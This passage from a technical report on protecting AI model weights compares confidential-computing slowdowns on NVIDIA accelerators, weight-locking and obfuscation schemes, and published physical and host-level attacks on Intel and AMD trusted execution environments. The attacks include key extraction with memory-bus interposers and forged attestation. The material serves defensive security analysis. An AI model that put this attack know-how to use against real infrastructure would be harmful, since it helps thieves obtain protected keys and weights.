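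The generations also differ in whether they encrypt NVLink, NVIDIA's link between accelerators. Blackwell encrypts it when several accelerators are assigned to one confidential virtual machine, but Hopper doesn't. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose Hopper's traffic, though equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to get. Once a model is loaded, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, not weights.

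### What slows the model after loading

In confidential mode, the accelerator still does arithmetic at full speed. The delays come from its communication with the CPU, which has to send every command over an encrypted channel.

Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command without confidential mode and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on one B200 using the serving program vLLM. Each step needed about 185 commands, so the extra time should have been about 2.3 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, and output fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second.

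Software can remove most of this delay. A program can record a sequence of commands once, as a "CUDA graph", and replay the sequence with a single command. In an artificial test with 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent every command separately. With a full recording, confidential mode made each step 4% longer.

Another delay occurs when the accelerator returns each new token to the CPU. Normally the CPU prepares the next step during the copy. In confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, leaving the accelerator idle. With 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, this reduced throughput by 39% on a standard version of SGLang, another serving program. Moving the copy to a separate thread lets the CPU prepare the next step in the meantime. After Asad and Grunseid made this and other changes, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B lost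 a median of 1.2% of its throughput across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

None of these delays comes from decrypting weights. Only commands and tokens cross the link at each step, and they amount to very little data, so confidential mode can slow a model very little even if the model fills terabytes.

Large models also have to pass intermediate results between accelerators. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, someone replied that performance would not degrade, because Blackwell has encryption hardware for these links. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 18% loss of bandwidth on the links, and small transfers took about four times as long.

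The loss depends on the length of the answer. In tests of MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, on eight B200s with 1,024-token prompts, the loss was about 3% with 2,048-token answers and 14% with 256-token answers. The accelerators exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. Using four accelerators instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput.

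### Measured costs

In early benchmarks of the H100, confidential mode slowed a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing, which suggested that larger models slow down less. Later measurements vary far more. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds the company's own tests on the B300.

| Hardware | Model and work | Reported cost | Measured by |
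|---|---|---|---|
| One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens in and out | 35–63% | Schambach and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | about 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% | NVIDIA |
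| Eight B200s | Training a 41B model | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight H200s | Further training of Gemma 4 31B | 18–32% | Verma and Drean |
| Eight B300s | Further training of Llama 3.3 70B | 21–30% | Verma and Drean |

The first row looks hard to reconcile with the early Hopper results, since both concern models of the same size. Schambach and colleagues used very short requests, and their overhead fell from 63% to 35% as they increased the number of requests handled together from 1 to 64. That pattern fits a fixed delay per step, because a small model with few requests finishes each step quickly and the delay takes up a larger share of the time. The software version may have mattered too. Schambach and colleagues also report "negligible overhead", but this covers only what their own system adds to a machine already in confidential mode.

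Verma and Drean saw an equally wide range of slowdowns on the B300. With vLLM, which its developers had not adapted to confidential mode, the time between tokens rose by about 30% under heavy load and more than doubled under light load. With adapted software, the increase could be as low as 1%. A developer planning to protect a model therefore needs to test it with their own software and typical requests, because the chip and the model's size alone don't predict the slowdown well.

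All the Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential computing products or services and may want the slowdown to look small. NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but the losses in its 14 test settings average just under 4%. Verma and Drean published the least favourable results of the three, although they work for Tinfoil, which runs all its models in confidential mode. They generally ran each setting only once per mode, so small differences in their figures may be noise.

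Encryption slows training more than it slows running a finished model, because the accelerators exchange more data during training. In Verma and Drean's tests, the slowdown was greatest for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. LoRA needs less arithmetic per step than training all the weights but almost as much coordination between accelerators, so the delays take up a larger share of each step.

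These slowdowns matter to an owner who wants to train inside a TEE so that no unencrypted copy of the weights ever exists outside one. If the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4 were all for computing time, making the run 13% longer would have added about $10 million. These tests used a single machine, and the slowdown could be considerably greater across the large clusters used for frontier training, because accelerators in confidential mode can't exchange data directly with a network card.

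### Work that keeps using the link

Confidential mode most slows work that moves a lot of data between the CPU and the accelerator. When a model is too big for their accelerators, some operators keep part of it in the CPU's memory and send that part over whenever a step needs it. If each step needs 10 gigabytes, the transfer takes about 0.2 seconds at the B200's unencrypted rate and one second at 10 gigabytes a second.

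The same problem affects operators who store a conversation's intermediate results in CPU memory to free up space in HBM. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping both the weights and those results on the accelerator. Confidential mode takes up only about 0.7 GB of a B200's 183 GB of memory.

Newer hardware may remove much of this penalty. The TDISP standard lets a confidential virtual machine give an accelerator direct access to its memory, while circuits at both ends of the link encrypt the traffic, so the data no longer need to pass through a bounce buffer. Nertney and Mandakolathur list this as a future option for Blackwell accelerators with compatible CPUs, and Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary support wasn't yet available on their system in 2026. TDISP speeds up loading and transfers, but the weights still end up unencrypted in HBM.

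### Decrypting inside the chip

Phones, small robots and other small devices often have no separate accelerator memory to isolate. The CPU and the accelerator share the same memory chips, so a program that controls the operating system may be able to read the model directly. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) used administrator rights, and no software flaw, to recover every byte of the weights of three small vision and language models on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer. The test shows that encrypting only the stored file achieves very little on such a device once someone has administrator rights. It doesn't show a weakness in any encryption scheme, because the device had no protection for the weights.

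Tessera is Naskar's design for keeping the weights encrypted in shared memory. A decryption engine sits between the memory and the accelerator, and handles 64 bytes at a time:

1. The accelerator requests 64 bytes from a memory address.
2. While the memory fetches them, the engine uses AES to compute a keystream, a string of random-looking bits, from the model's key, a nonce and the address.
3. When the encrypted bytes arrive, the engine combines them with the keystream by exclusive-or, which gives the original weights.
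4. The engine writes the weights to memory on the accelerator itself, which the CPU can't read, and the accelerator uses them from there.

The address has to be part of the calculation. If the engine used one keystream everywhere, someone could combine two encrypted pieces by exclusive-or, and the keystream would cancel out:

(A ⊕ S) ⊕ (B ⊕ S) = A ⊕ B

Here A and B are two pieces of the weights and S is the keystream. Neural networks often contain long runs of zeros. If B is all zeros, the result is A itself.

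The engine gets the model's key in a form similar to the wrapped keys described earlier. The developer encrypts this key for a particular device, whose private key is fused into the chip, and also ties it to an approved application.

To check whether decryption would cause delays, Naskar timed keystream calculation and memory access on three existing machines. On an Intel laptop processor, calculating the keystream for 64 bytes took 4.2 nanoseconds and a memory access took 71.6. On two Jetson computers, the calculation took 12 to 17 nanoseconds and the access about 40. The keystream would therefore be ready before the data arrived. From these timings, Naskar projects a speed of 22.1 gigabytes a second, 98.4% of the memory's calculated maximum.

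Nobody has built the chip, and Naskar describes the modelled speeds as idealised upper bounds. Even if the delay for one piece of data is hidden, the engine would have to work on several pieces at once to sustain 22.1 gigabytes a second. At that speed, another 64 bytes arrive every 2.9 nanoseconds, but the Intel processor needed 4.2 nanoseconds for each keystream. Naskar assumes that the engine can do this, and encryption hardware commonly does, so the projection is plausible but untested.

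A data-centre accelerator would need far more of this hardware. At Tessera's projected speed, it would take about 360 engines to keep up with one Blackwell accelerator's HBM, and about 1,000 for a Rubin. Jain and colleagues consider the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive, because the accelerator reads it so often and so fast. They may be right for current designs, but the RTX PRO 6000 already encrypts traffic to its external memory, so decryption at every read is possible on a commercial GPU. None of these measurements shows how much chip area, power and delay it would add at HBM speeds.

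Even an accelerator that decrypted weights at every read would hold some of them unencrypted in its on-chip memory. Someone who copied the main memory chips would get only encrypted data, but Naskar's design still relies on the chip itself and on the firmware that keeps the CPU out of the accelerator's memory. It also doesn't address attacks that involve opening the chip, disturbing its operation or measuring its physical emissions.

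### Calculating without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would let a server run a model without decrypting its weights. The server would combine the encrypted weights with a user's input and get an encrypted answer, without ever having the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged the technique too immature in 2025.

The usual schemes hide each value by adding a small amount of random noise. Every calculation increases the noise, and multiplication increases it most. The server has to run a slow procedure to reduce the noise before it makes the answer unrecoverable. A large model multiplies numbers through dozens of layers for every token, so the server would have to run this procedure many times. The schemes also work mainly by addition and multiplication, so the designer has to approximate the other functions language models need, such as exponentials, and these approximations add more multiplications.

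Encrypted numbers are also usually larger than the originals. If encryption made the weights ten times as large, the machine in the earlier example would have to read 50 terabytes a second instead of 5, in addition to doing the extra arithmetic.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes cryptographic methods for proving that a computer ran a given program correctly. A customer could use such a proof to check which model produced an answer, but whoever runs the model still needs its weights.

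Faster algorithms and special chips may make homomorphic encryption practical for large models. The owner would still have to decrypt the answers, because the server can't hold the key without also being able to decrypt the weights. A thief with the encrypted model could run it but not read its output, and customers would get no readable answers while the owner's decryption service was offline.

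## Models altered to work only on chosen hardware

In the systems described so far, the decrypted weights would work on any suitable machine if someone copied them out. Some researchers try to prevent this by altering the model itself, so that a copy works badly or not at all on other hardware. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024). Their methods are meant for models that run on customers' own devices, where a TEE may be missing or too slow. One example is a diagnostic model that should run only on a particular MRI machine.

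They assume an attacker who has the model's weights and architecture but no authorised hardware (position 1). They don't try to stop anyone with physical access to an authorised machine. They warn that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker with enough effort and the right access could get around them.

### Soft locks

A soft-locked model still runs on other hardware, but more slowly or less accurately. The lock relies on two common ways of reducing the computing resources a model needs. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Both save the most time on chips with circuits designed for them, and chips differ in what they support.

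A thief can normally prune or quantise a stolen model to suit the hardware they have, with little loss of accuracy. Clifford and colleagues train the model a little further so that this ruins it. Training ordinarily adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors. They use a combined loss:

L(authorised) + λ × (ε − L(unauthorised))²

The first term is the model's loss in the form the owner wants to use. The second is smallest when the model's loss in the unwanted form equals ε, a deliberately bad target. The number λ sets how much the second term counts.

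The researchers tested the locks on three image classifiers and the language model BERT, all tiny by current standards. One classifier, ResNet50, sorted pictures from the standard CIFAR-10 test set into ten categories with 93% accuracy. After they locked it against pruning, removing a quarter of its weights cut its accuracy to 10%, the level of random guessing. The same pruning had almost no effect on the unlocked model.

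Locks against quantisation were less reliable. The accuracy of a smaller classifier, ResNet18, fell from 90% to 28% when it was converted from a 16-bit format to 8-bit integers. But an attempt to make it work in one 8-bit format and fail in another reduced its accuracy in both, to 47% in the authorised format and only six points lower in the other.

A soft lock adds no overhead when the model runs, and applying one took about an hour on one GPU. But a thief can also leave the model in its authorised form and imitate the missing hardware features in software. Clifford and colleagues tested this on OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The imitation roughly halved the model's speed, a minor drawback for a thief who has avoided the cost of training. Speed fell from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens a second for pruning and from 3,505 to 1,865 for quantisation.

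Further training can also remove the lock if the thief has suitable data. When the lock targeted 50% pruning, the image classifiers recovered most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data. They did not fully recover when it targeted 5% or 25%. BERT recovered about as quickly as an ordinary pruned BERT learns the same task. In some settings, adding random noise to the weights restored much of the accuracy without any training. A soft lock may therefore discourage casual copying, but it would not stop a thief with money to spend on removing it.

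### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key computed from a fingerprint, a value the device measures on itself. The file contains only the scrambled weights. When the model loads, the device measures its fingerprint, computes the key and restores the weights in memory. Clifford and colleagues propose three fingerprints.

| Fingerprint | What the device measures | Entropy | Which devices share it |
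|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Processor cycles needed for a fixed series of additions | At most 20 bits | Several related GPU models |
| Finite precision | Rounding errors in a fixed calculation | Unknown | GPUs of the same model with the same software, and sometimes related models |
| SRAM | The contents of on-chip memory at power-on | Over 256 bits | One chip or a chosen group |

The SRAM fingerprint, a physical unclonable function, is the only one of the three known to have enough entropy to make guessing impractical. It isn't ready to use because the firmware support it needs is missing, as Clifford and colleagues note in a 2025 poster.

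In tests on ResNet18, the right fingerprint restored the original accuracy of 95.4%, and any other fingerprint gave 10%. Unscrambling happened only at loading and took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the method. Because the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same unoptimised code would need between about eight hours and three days for a trillion-parameter model. The CPU core in Asad and Grunseid's tests could decrypt a terabyte in 72 seconds, so loading time should not be a serious obstacle.

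### How far this resembles environmental keying

Hard locks are environmental keying applied to weights. In the simplest version, the key is the SHA-256 hash of the fingerprint, which is the key K = H(N) in Riordan and Schneier's second construction. The file doesn't contain the key, and the owner doesn't have to store it or send it to the device. Soft locks have no key and resemble environmental keying only in their purpose.

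Clifford and colleagues' method improves on the Gauss malware in one respect. Gauss stores a hash that analysts can use to check their guesses, but a locked model doesn't need one because the authorised device measures its fingerprint directly instead of searching for it.

Even without a stored hash, a guesser might recognise the right key from the weights it produces. Real weights mostly cluster around zero, while decryption with a wrong key gives values spread evenly over the whole range. Clifford and colleagues therefore convert the weights to evenly spread values before encrypting them, and store the table that reverses the conversion alongside the model. Any key then produces something that looks like weights, and the guesser has to run the model to test the key. On ResNet18 this raised the time per guess from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, and the difference should be greater for larger models.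 Unlike Gauss's repeated hashing, this doesn't slow the authorised device, which never has to test the model.

Slowing down each guess doesn't adequately protect a fingerprint with low entropy. At 1.3 seconds per guess, one processor could try all 2²⁰ possible clock fingerprints in about 16 days, and a thousand processors could do it in 23 minutes. Few of those values seem to occur in practice, as an appendix to the paper lists only ten for nearly forty combinations of GPU and software. The finite-precision fingerprint also depends on which GPU and software the owner uses, so it may be easier to guess than its 256-bit length suggests.

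Every GPU of the right model, running the right software, gives the same clock or finite-precision fingerprint, so a thief may be able to buy or rent one and measure the fingerprint instead of guessing it. Kaspersky's analysts couldn't do this with Gauss, because they didn't know whose computer to look for.

Hard locks are also as fragile as environmental keying. An H100's clock fingerprint changed when its software version changed, so a routine update could lock out the owner. Once an authorised machine has loaded the model, an intruder who controls the host (position 2) may be able to read the restored weights.

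Ordinary encryption already stops a thief who has only the file, so a hard lock's practical advantage is that it needs no key management or special security hardware, which could matter for a cheap device. The owner of a frontier model can afford both, and random secrets inside the chips protect the model better than a hard lock does.

### Training a model around a key

An older idea is to build the key into the training. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed this in 2020 as the Hardware Protected Neural Network, which Clifford and colleagues describe as a forerunner of their hard locks. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and a secret bit determines whether the sign of that sum is flipped. The network learns with these flips in place, so it later needs a chip that holds the same bits. With the wrong key, small image classifiers lost 70 to 80% of their accuracy. Fine-tuning on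 a small part of the original training data restored much of the lost accuracy.

Researchers are still developing such schemes. In *Authority Backdoor* (2025), a ResNet-18 classifier classifies images reliably only if the input includes a pattern generated from a hardware fingerprint. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.13% with the pattern and 6.02% without it, which is worse than guessing. *LLA* (2025) extends key-based locking to generative models. It puts a small locking circuit in the accelerator and keeps the key in a tamper-proof module. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) addresses the problem that many earlier schemes assume the owner will never update the model.

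Poor accuracy without the key shows only that a plain copy of the model is useless. An attacker may still be able to recover usable weights or keep querying the device. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a survey, distinguishes both of these from copying a locked model.

*Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) reports the recovery of a model's key and weights in a couple of minutes. The attack exploited how the scheme used the key, not the circuit that produced it, a physical unclonable function. Each correct bit slightly improved the model's accuracy, so the attacker could test the bits one at a time. For a 256-bit key, that takes a few hundred tests instead of up to 2²⁵⁶. Lynn and colleagues' example of five passwords that an attacker can check separately has the same flaw.

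### Shielding part of a model

Phones and PCs often have a TEE on the CPU but none on the GPU. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) report in *No Privacy Left Outside* that running a whole model in such a TEE can make it up to 50 times slower. Many designers therefore protect only part of the model and run the rest on the ordinary GPU. Tessera would avoid this compromise by decrypting all the weights in hardware, but it needs a new chip.

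The main objection to partial protection is that a thief can infer much about the hidden part from the exposed part. The thief can fill the gaps with weights from a similar public model and then fine-tune the result. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack against five kinds of shielding, which hid the first layers, the last layers, randomly chosen middle layers, the largest weights, or the non-linear steps between layers. The fifth kind also disguised the weights sent to the GPU.

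The attacker could start from a public model and query the protected one, but only on a number of examples equal to less than 1% of its training data. The resulting copy was poor when the TEE hid the whole model. Copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate when the TEE hid only part of the model, and 4.24 times as accurate with no protection, so partial shielding achieved very little.

In TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own design, the developer chooses what to hide before training. A public model stays on the GPU, and the developer trains small private additions that stay in the TEE. Attackers did no better than when the TEE hid the whole model, and the design needed about a tenth as much computation as earlier designs. It works because the exposed part was already public, and a company that trained its entire model privately has no such part.

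### Disguising the weights

Another approach is to give the GPU all the large weight matrices in disguised form. Suppose W is a matrix of weights and X is the input. The TEE could add a random matrix R to the weights, let the GPU calculate X(W + R), and subtract XR from the answer:

X(W + R) − XR = XW

If R is fully random, it hides W well, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so the TEE could have calculated XW itself. Designers therefore hide W in ways that need less computation. They shuffle the columns of the matrix, multiply each column by a secret number, or add a mask with a simple structure.

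Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the disguises in seven published schemes are all combinations of four such operations. Even the strongest combination leaves the columns similar to those of the public model the owner started from. The researchers used that similarity to build copies that performed nearly as well as the originals.

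Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke one of the seven, ArrowCloak, without training data or queries to the protected model. Their reconstructed classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of inputs. ArrowCloak's designers had published it in 2025, in the same paper that broke five earlier defences. They had argued that undoing it was as hard as a well-known cryptographic problem, but Liu and colleagues found that the argument doesn't hold.

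A more complicated mask gives better protection, but the TEE has more to store and calculate. When Liu and colleagues increased the mask's rank (the number of independent patterns it contains) from 64 to 512, agreement on a two-way classification task fell from 95.53% to 48.05%, about the level of chance.

Zhou and colleagues propose two additional operations, which on average reduced the copies to the quality available to someone who can only query the model. They tested this defence only against their existing attack, not one adapted to it, and don't claim that it is secure in general. That caution is sensible, because ArrowCloak also withstood the attack it was designed to stop.

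These results may overstate the danger to a frontier model. In each test, the thief had the public model that the owner had fine-tuned to make the protected one, and the largest model Zhou and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters. If a company trains its model from scratch and keeps every version private, the thief has no public version to start from. The company also has less reason to split the model, because data-centre accelerators such as the H100 have their own TEEs.

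### LoREnc

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, remove a small but important component from each weight matrix. They write the matrix as

W = W̃ + L

where L contains the few patterns that contribute most to W, usually four. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, L takes only 8,000 numbers to describe, compared with a million for W. The file on the device contains W̃.

The owner combines L with a LoRA adapter, which fits the model to a task. An authorised device keeps part of the combined adapter in secure hardware as a restoration key. The device adds everything together to get the original fine-tuned model, apart from negligible rounding errors. The method needs no retraining. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, it added 0.19% to the parameter count and 0.22% to the running time on a smartphone.

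Without the key, the image generator produced meaningless pictures, and the language model GPT-2 repeated the same word. Ahn and colleagues then fine-tuned the damaged image generator to see how much they could restore. They compared LoREnc with NNSplitter, an earlier scheme that alters a small fraction of the weights. They measured how well the pictures matched their descriptions, and the undamaged model scored 0.267.

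| Examples used for fine-tuning | NNSplitter | LoREnc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.187 | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.240 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.267 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.267 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.251 | 0.231 |

LoREnc clearly holds up better than NNSplitter, which could be completely undone with a thousand examples. Ahn and colleagues conclude that it "consistently prevents meaningful [foundation model] recovery". That seems too strong for the last row, where the model regained about three-quarters of its lost score after a single pass through a hundred thousand captioned pictures, which are not hard to find. Ahn and colleagues aim for practical resistance rather than cryptographic security, and they exclude physical attacks and leaked keys.

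A company considering partial protection has to compare the cost of restoring the model with the cost of training it. If a thief could restore a model like GPT-4 for 1% of the $78 million that RAND cited for its training, the theft would save the thief over $77 million. Encrypting the whole file leaves the thief no working part to start from.

### Weights built into silicon

Taalas, a startup in Toronto, builds the weights into the chip. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls it a technology demonstrator and reports the company's figure of almost 17,000 tokens a second for each user. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) reports the company's claim that this is 73 times as fast as an NVIDIA H200, at a tenth of the power. AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026.

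The chip saves time and energy because it doesn't have to fetch weights from HBM. Some of the advantage may come from storing the weights less precisely. Willison (2026) quotes Taalas's description of the model as "aggressively quantized", with a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit weights.

In exchange, the owner gives up most updates, because a new model needs a new chip. Taalas says that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change, and that preparing the new design for production takes about two months. CNX Software (2026) reports that the chip also accepts LoRA adapters, so the owner can adjust the model without replacing the chip. The chip also limits the model's size. Taalas is designing its second chip for models of about 20 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 of them.

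Hardwiring could also protect the weights, since a server with such a chip needs no weight file for an intruder to copy. But nobody seems to have published a test of whether someone could read the weights out of the chip. Nobody has much reason to try this on the HC1, because anyone can download the model it runs, Llama 3.1 8B.

Someone with physical possession of the chip (position 3) could in principle open it and examine the layers that hold the weights. The cost of doing this for billions of weights is unknown. A thief could also use the chip as it is, because it holds the whole model. It needs no decryption key, so a key broker could not prevent this by withholding one. The model's owner also has to trust the factory, because the design it receives includes the weights.

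## How protected hardware has been broken

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the TEEs in the two companies' server processors, with equipment costing under $1,000. TDX and SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine. All three attacks require physical possession of a machine (position 3). Depending on the attack, the researchers obtained readable memory, secret keys, or false evidence that a verifier accepts. The table adds an attack from 2024 and two from 2026.

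| Attack | Target | Access and equipment | What the researchers obtained | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, $10 | Access to protected memory | Firmware fixes, advice to use locked memory modules |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, under €50 | Readable memory and a provisioning key on Intel, forged reports on AMD | Out of scope |
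| WireTap (September 2025) | Intel SGX | Physical, under $1,000 | An attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical, under $1,000 | A provisioning key on Intel, a program's signing keys on AMD | Out of scope |
| BadFuse (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host, no physical access | The seed behind the chip's attestation keys | No action |
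| Attack disclosed in August 2026 | Several AMD EPYC generations | Physical, cost not published | Potentially, control of the security processor | Out of scope, but fixed in firmware |

### Watching encrypted memory

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. The 2025 attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot. The idea goes back at least to 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues monitored this connection to see which addresses a protected program used (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). The equipment has since become much cheaper. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost at about $170,000, and shows that a hobbyist can build an interposer with tweezers, a soldering iron and second-hand parts.

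WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so a program that writes the same value to the same address twice sends the same ciphertext across the connection both times. When only a few values are possible, an attacker can work out which ciphertext stands for which value without breaking AES. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes this as a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext for low-entropy data.

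This resembles the dictionary attack on environmental keys. A signing key may have 256 bits of entropy, but if a program uses it four bits at a time, each piece has only 16 possible values. An attacker who can identify each of the 64 pieces separately has to distinguish about a thousand possibilities instead of 2²⁵⁶.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks by mixing in a value that changed with every write. According to Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), Intel discontinued it partly for performance reasons. Intel left this protection out of the server version to encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the encryption in existing processors, so they expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

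Battering RAM also alters the traffic, using an interposer that makes more than one address lead to the same place in memory. This gives the attacker a second route to protected data. De Meulemeester (2026) reports that the team could read and write protected memory in plaintext on Intel's SGX. BadRAM had created a similar route by making a memory module misreport its size, using equipment that SecurityWeek said cost $10. AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware fixes and advice to use modules whose settings lock (*Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*). Battering RAM gets past the firmware fixes because its interposer can create the second route after the server has started and finished its checks.

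### Extracting keys

Keys are a better target than bulk data because they are small and give access to other things. SecurityWeek reports that researchers used the WireTap attack to extract a server's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted a more powerful key, the processor's provisioning key, from servers that Intel's attestation service rated fully up to date. A single Intel-signed program holds this key in its own TEE, and attestation for both SGX and TDX relies on that program. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors can hide the encrypted memory from the host's software, but not from someone monitoring the memory modules.

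Earlier physical attacks targeted AMD's security processor, a small separate processor that manages the TEE and signs its attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) recounts these attacks. In 2021 Buhren and colleagues disturbed the chip's supply voltage so that it accepted altered firmware, and obtained the secrets used for attestation on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3. In 2023 three of them and a new colleague used similar techniques against the TPMs built into AMD's consumer processors.

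The August 2026 entry in the table comes from AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026). AMD considered the attack outside its threat model but fixed it in firmware released from November 2025. AMD lists a status bit for the fix, which should let a broker refuse servers that lack it. The company planned no fix for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD can replace the firmware on a security processor, but a chip's memory encryption is built into its circuits.

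### False evidence with a valid signature

A single extracted key can let an attacker forge attestation reports on computers other than the server it came from. Intel certifies each processor's provisioning key, which certifies the attestation key that signs the reports. With one provisioning key, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on a computer with no TEE.

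A key broker can't distinguish a forged report from a real one, because the forgery can contain the right random number, measurement and signature. The broker then encrypts the data key with the thief's public key. Pogorelec calls this a "sharp" limit of OPAQUE's manifest, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

If the broker accepts any genuine processor of an approved type, the thief doesn't need one of the owner's machines. They could buy a server of that type, extract its key in private and use it to request the data key for the entire fleet. This would get them past the hardware check, but they would still have to meet the broker's other conditions, such as showing who they are.

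The best demonstrations so far come from blockchain networks. Some of these networks admit any machine that passes attestation and give every member the same secret, much as a fleet of accelerators shares one data key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how the WireTap team joined the test version of one such network, Secret. The team forged evidence that passed Intel's verification software, and the network gave them its shared secret.

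Chuang and colleagues obtained Secret's master key another way, by reading a member's private key directly out of its TEE instead of using a stolen attestation key. Better checks on signatures would not have prevented this, because the machine and its software were genuine.

They also passed NVIDIA's attestation without using the protection it certifies. They forged the CPU's evidence, presented evidence from an accelerator in another computer as their own, and ran a language-model interface outside any TEE, all without breaking the accelerator. Kostal and colleagues' rule that a verifier must establish that the CPU and accelerator belong together is meant to prevent this, but it probably can't help if the verifier relies on the forged CPU evidence to establish the connection.

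Flashbots, which works on BuilderNet, one of the affected systems, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy that doesn't represent the security of the real system. That limits what the test shows about BuilderNet, but Chuang and colleagues' broader complaint still holds. Many applications use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the machine's operator, while the chipmakers rely on that operator to keep attackers away from the hardware.

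Nobody seems to have published such an attack on a broker that guards a commercial model's weights, but such a broker uses broadly the same exchange.

### Attacks through the host's software

BadFuse needs no physical contact with the server. Shen and Qin assume an attacker who controls the host and can change the firmware stored on its motherboard, which is an extreme version of position 2. They tested the attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP.

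AMD designed SEV-SNP's attestation keys to survive a break of old firmware. In its earlier TEEs, each chip had one permanent key, so someone who installed an outdated version with a known flaw could extract the key and forge reports for any version. SEV-SNP instead computes a chain of secrets, one for each firmware version. In simplified form:

S₂₅₅ = root seed, and Sᵢ₋₁ = H(Sᵢ)

Firmware version 20 receives the secret S₂₀. It can compute the secrets for versions 19 and below, but it would have to reverse the hash to get S₂₁. Only the chip's permanent boot code should handle the root seed.

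Shen and Qin obtained the root seed itself, which let them compute the whole chain and forge reports for any version. They first used a flaw in the boot code that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving details. They then found that AMD had blocked reads from the fuses that hold the seed but had not properly blocked writes, which was enough to reveal the seed.

AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. The attack does depend on that flaw, but nobody can change the boot code or replace the fused seed in a Milan processor, and a broker cannot tell a genuine report from one signed with a secret derived from that seed. To exclude this attack, an owner would have to stop accepting Milan processors, or accept only specific ones that have never left trusted hands.

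Attackers who control the host can also use side channels, indirect clues such as timing or power use. AMD's *SNPeek* responds to a toolkit that collects such clues from SEV-SNP machines, and AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to another set of side channels. AMD considers the techniques in both cases out of scope, although Zen 5 has features that address some of them. AMD advises developers to write programs whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. A slow side channel would be useless for copying a terabyte of weights, but it might be enough to steal a 32-byte data key.

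### What NVIDIA's threat model excludes

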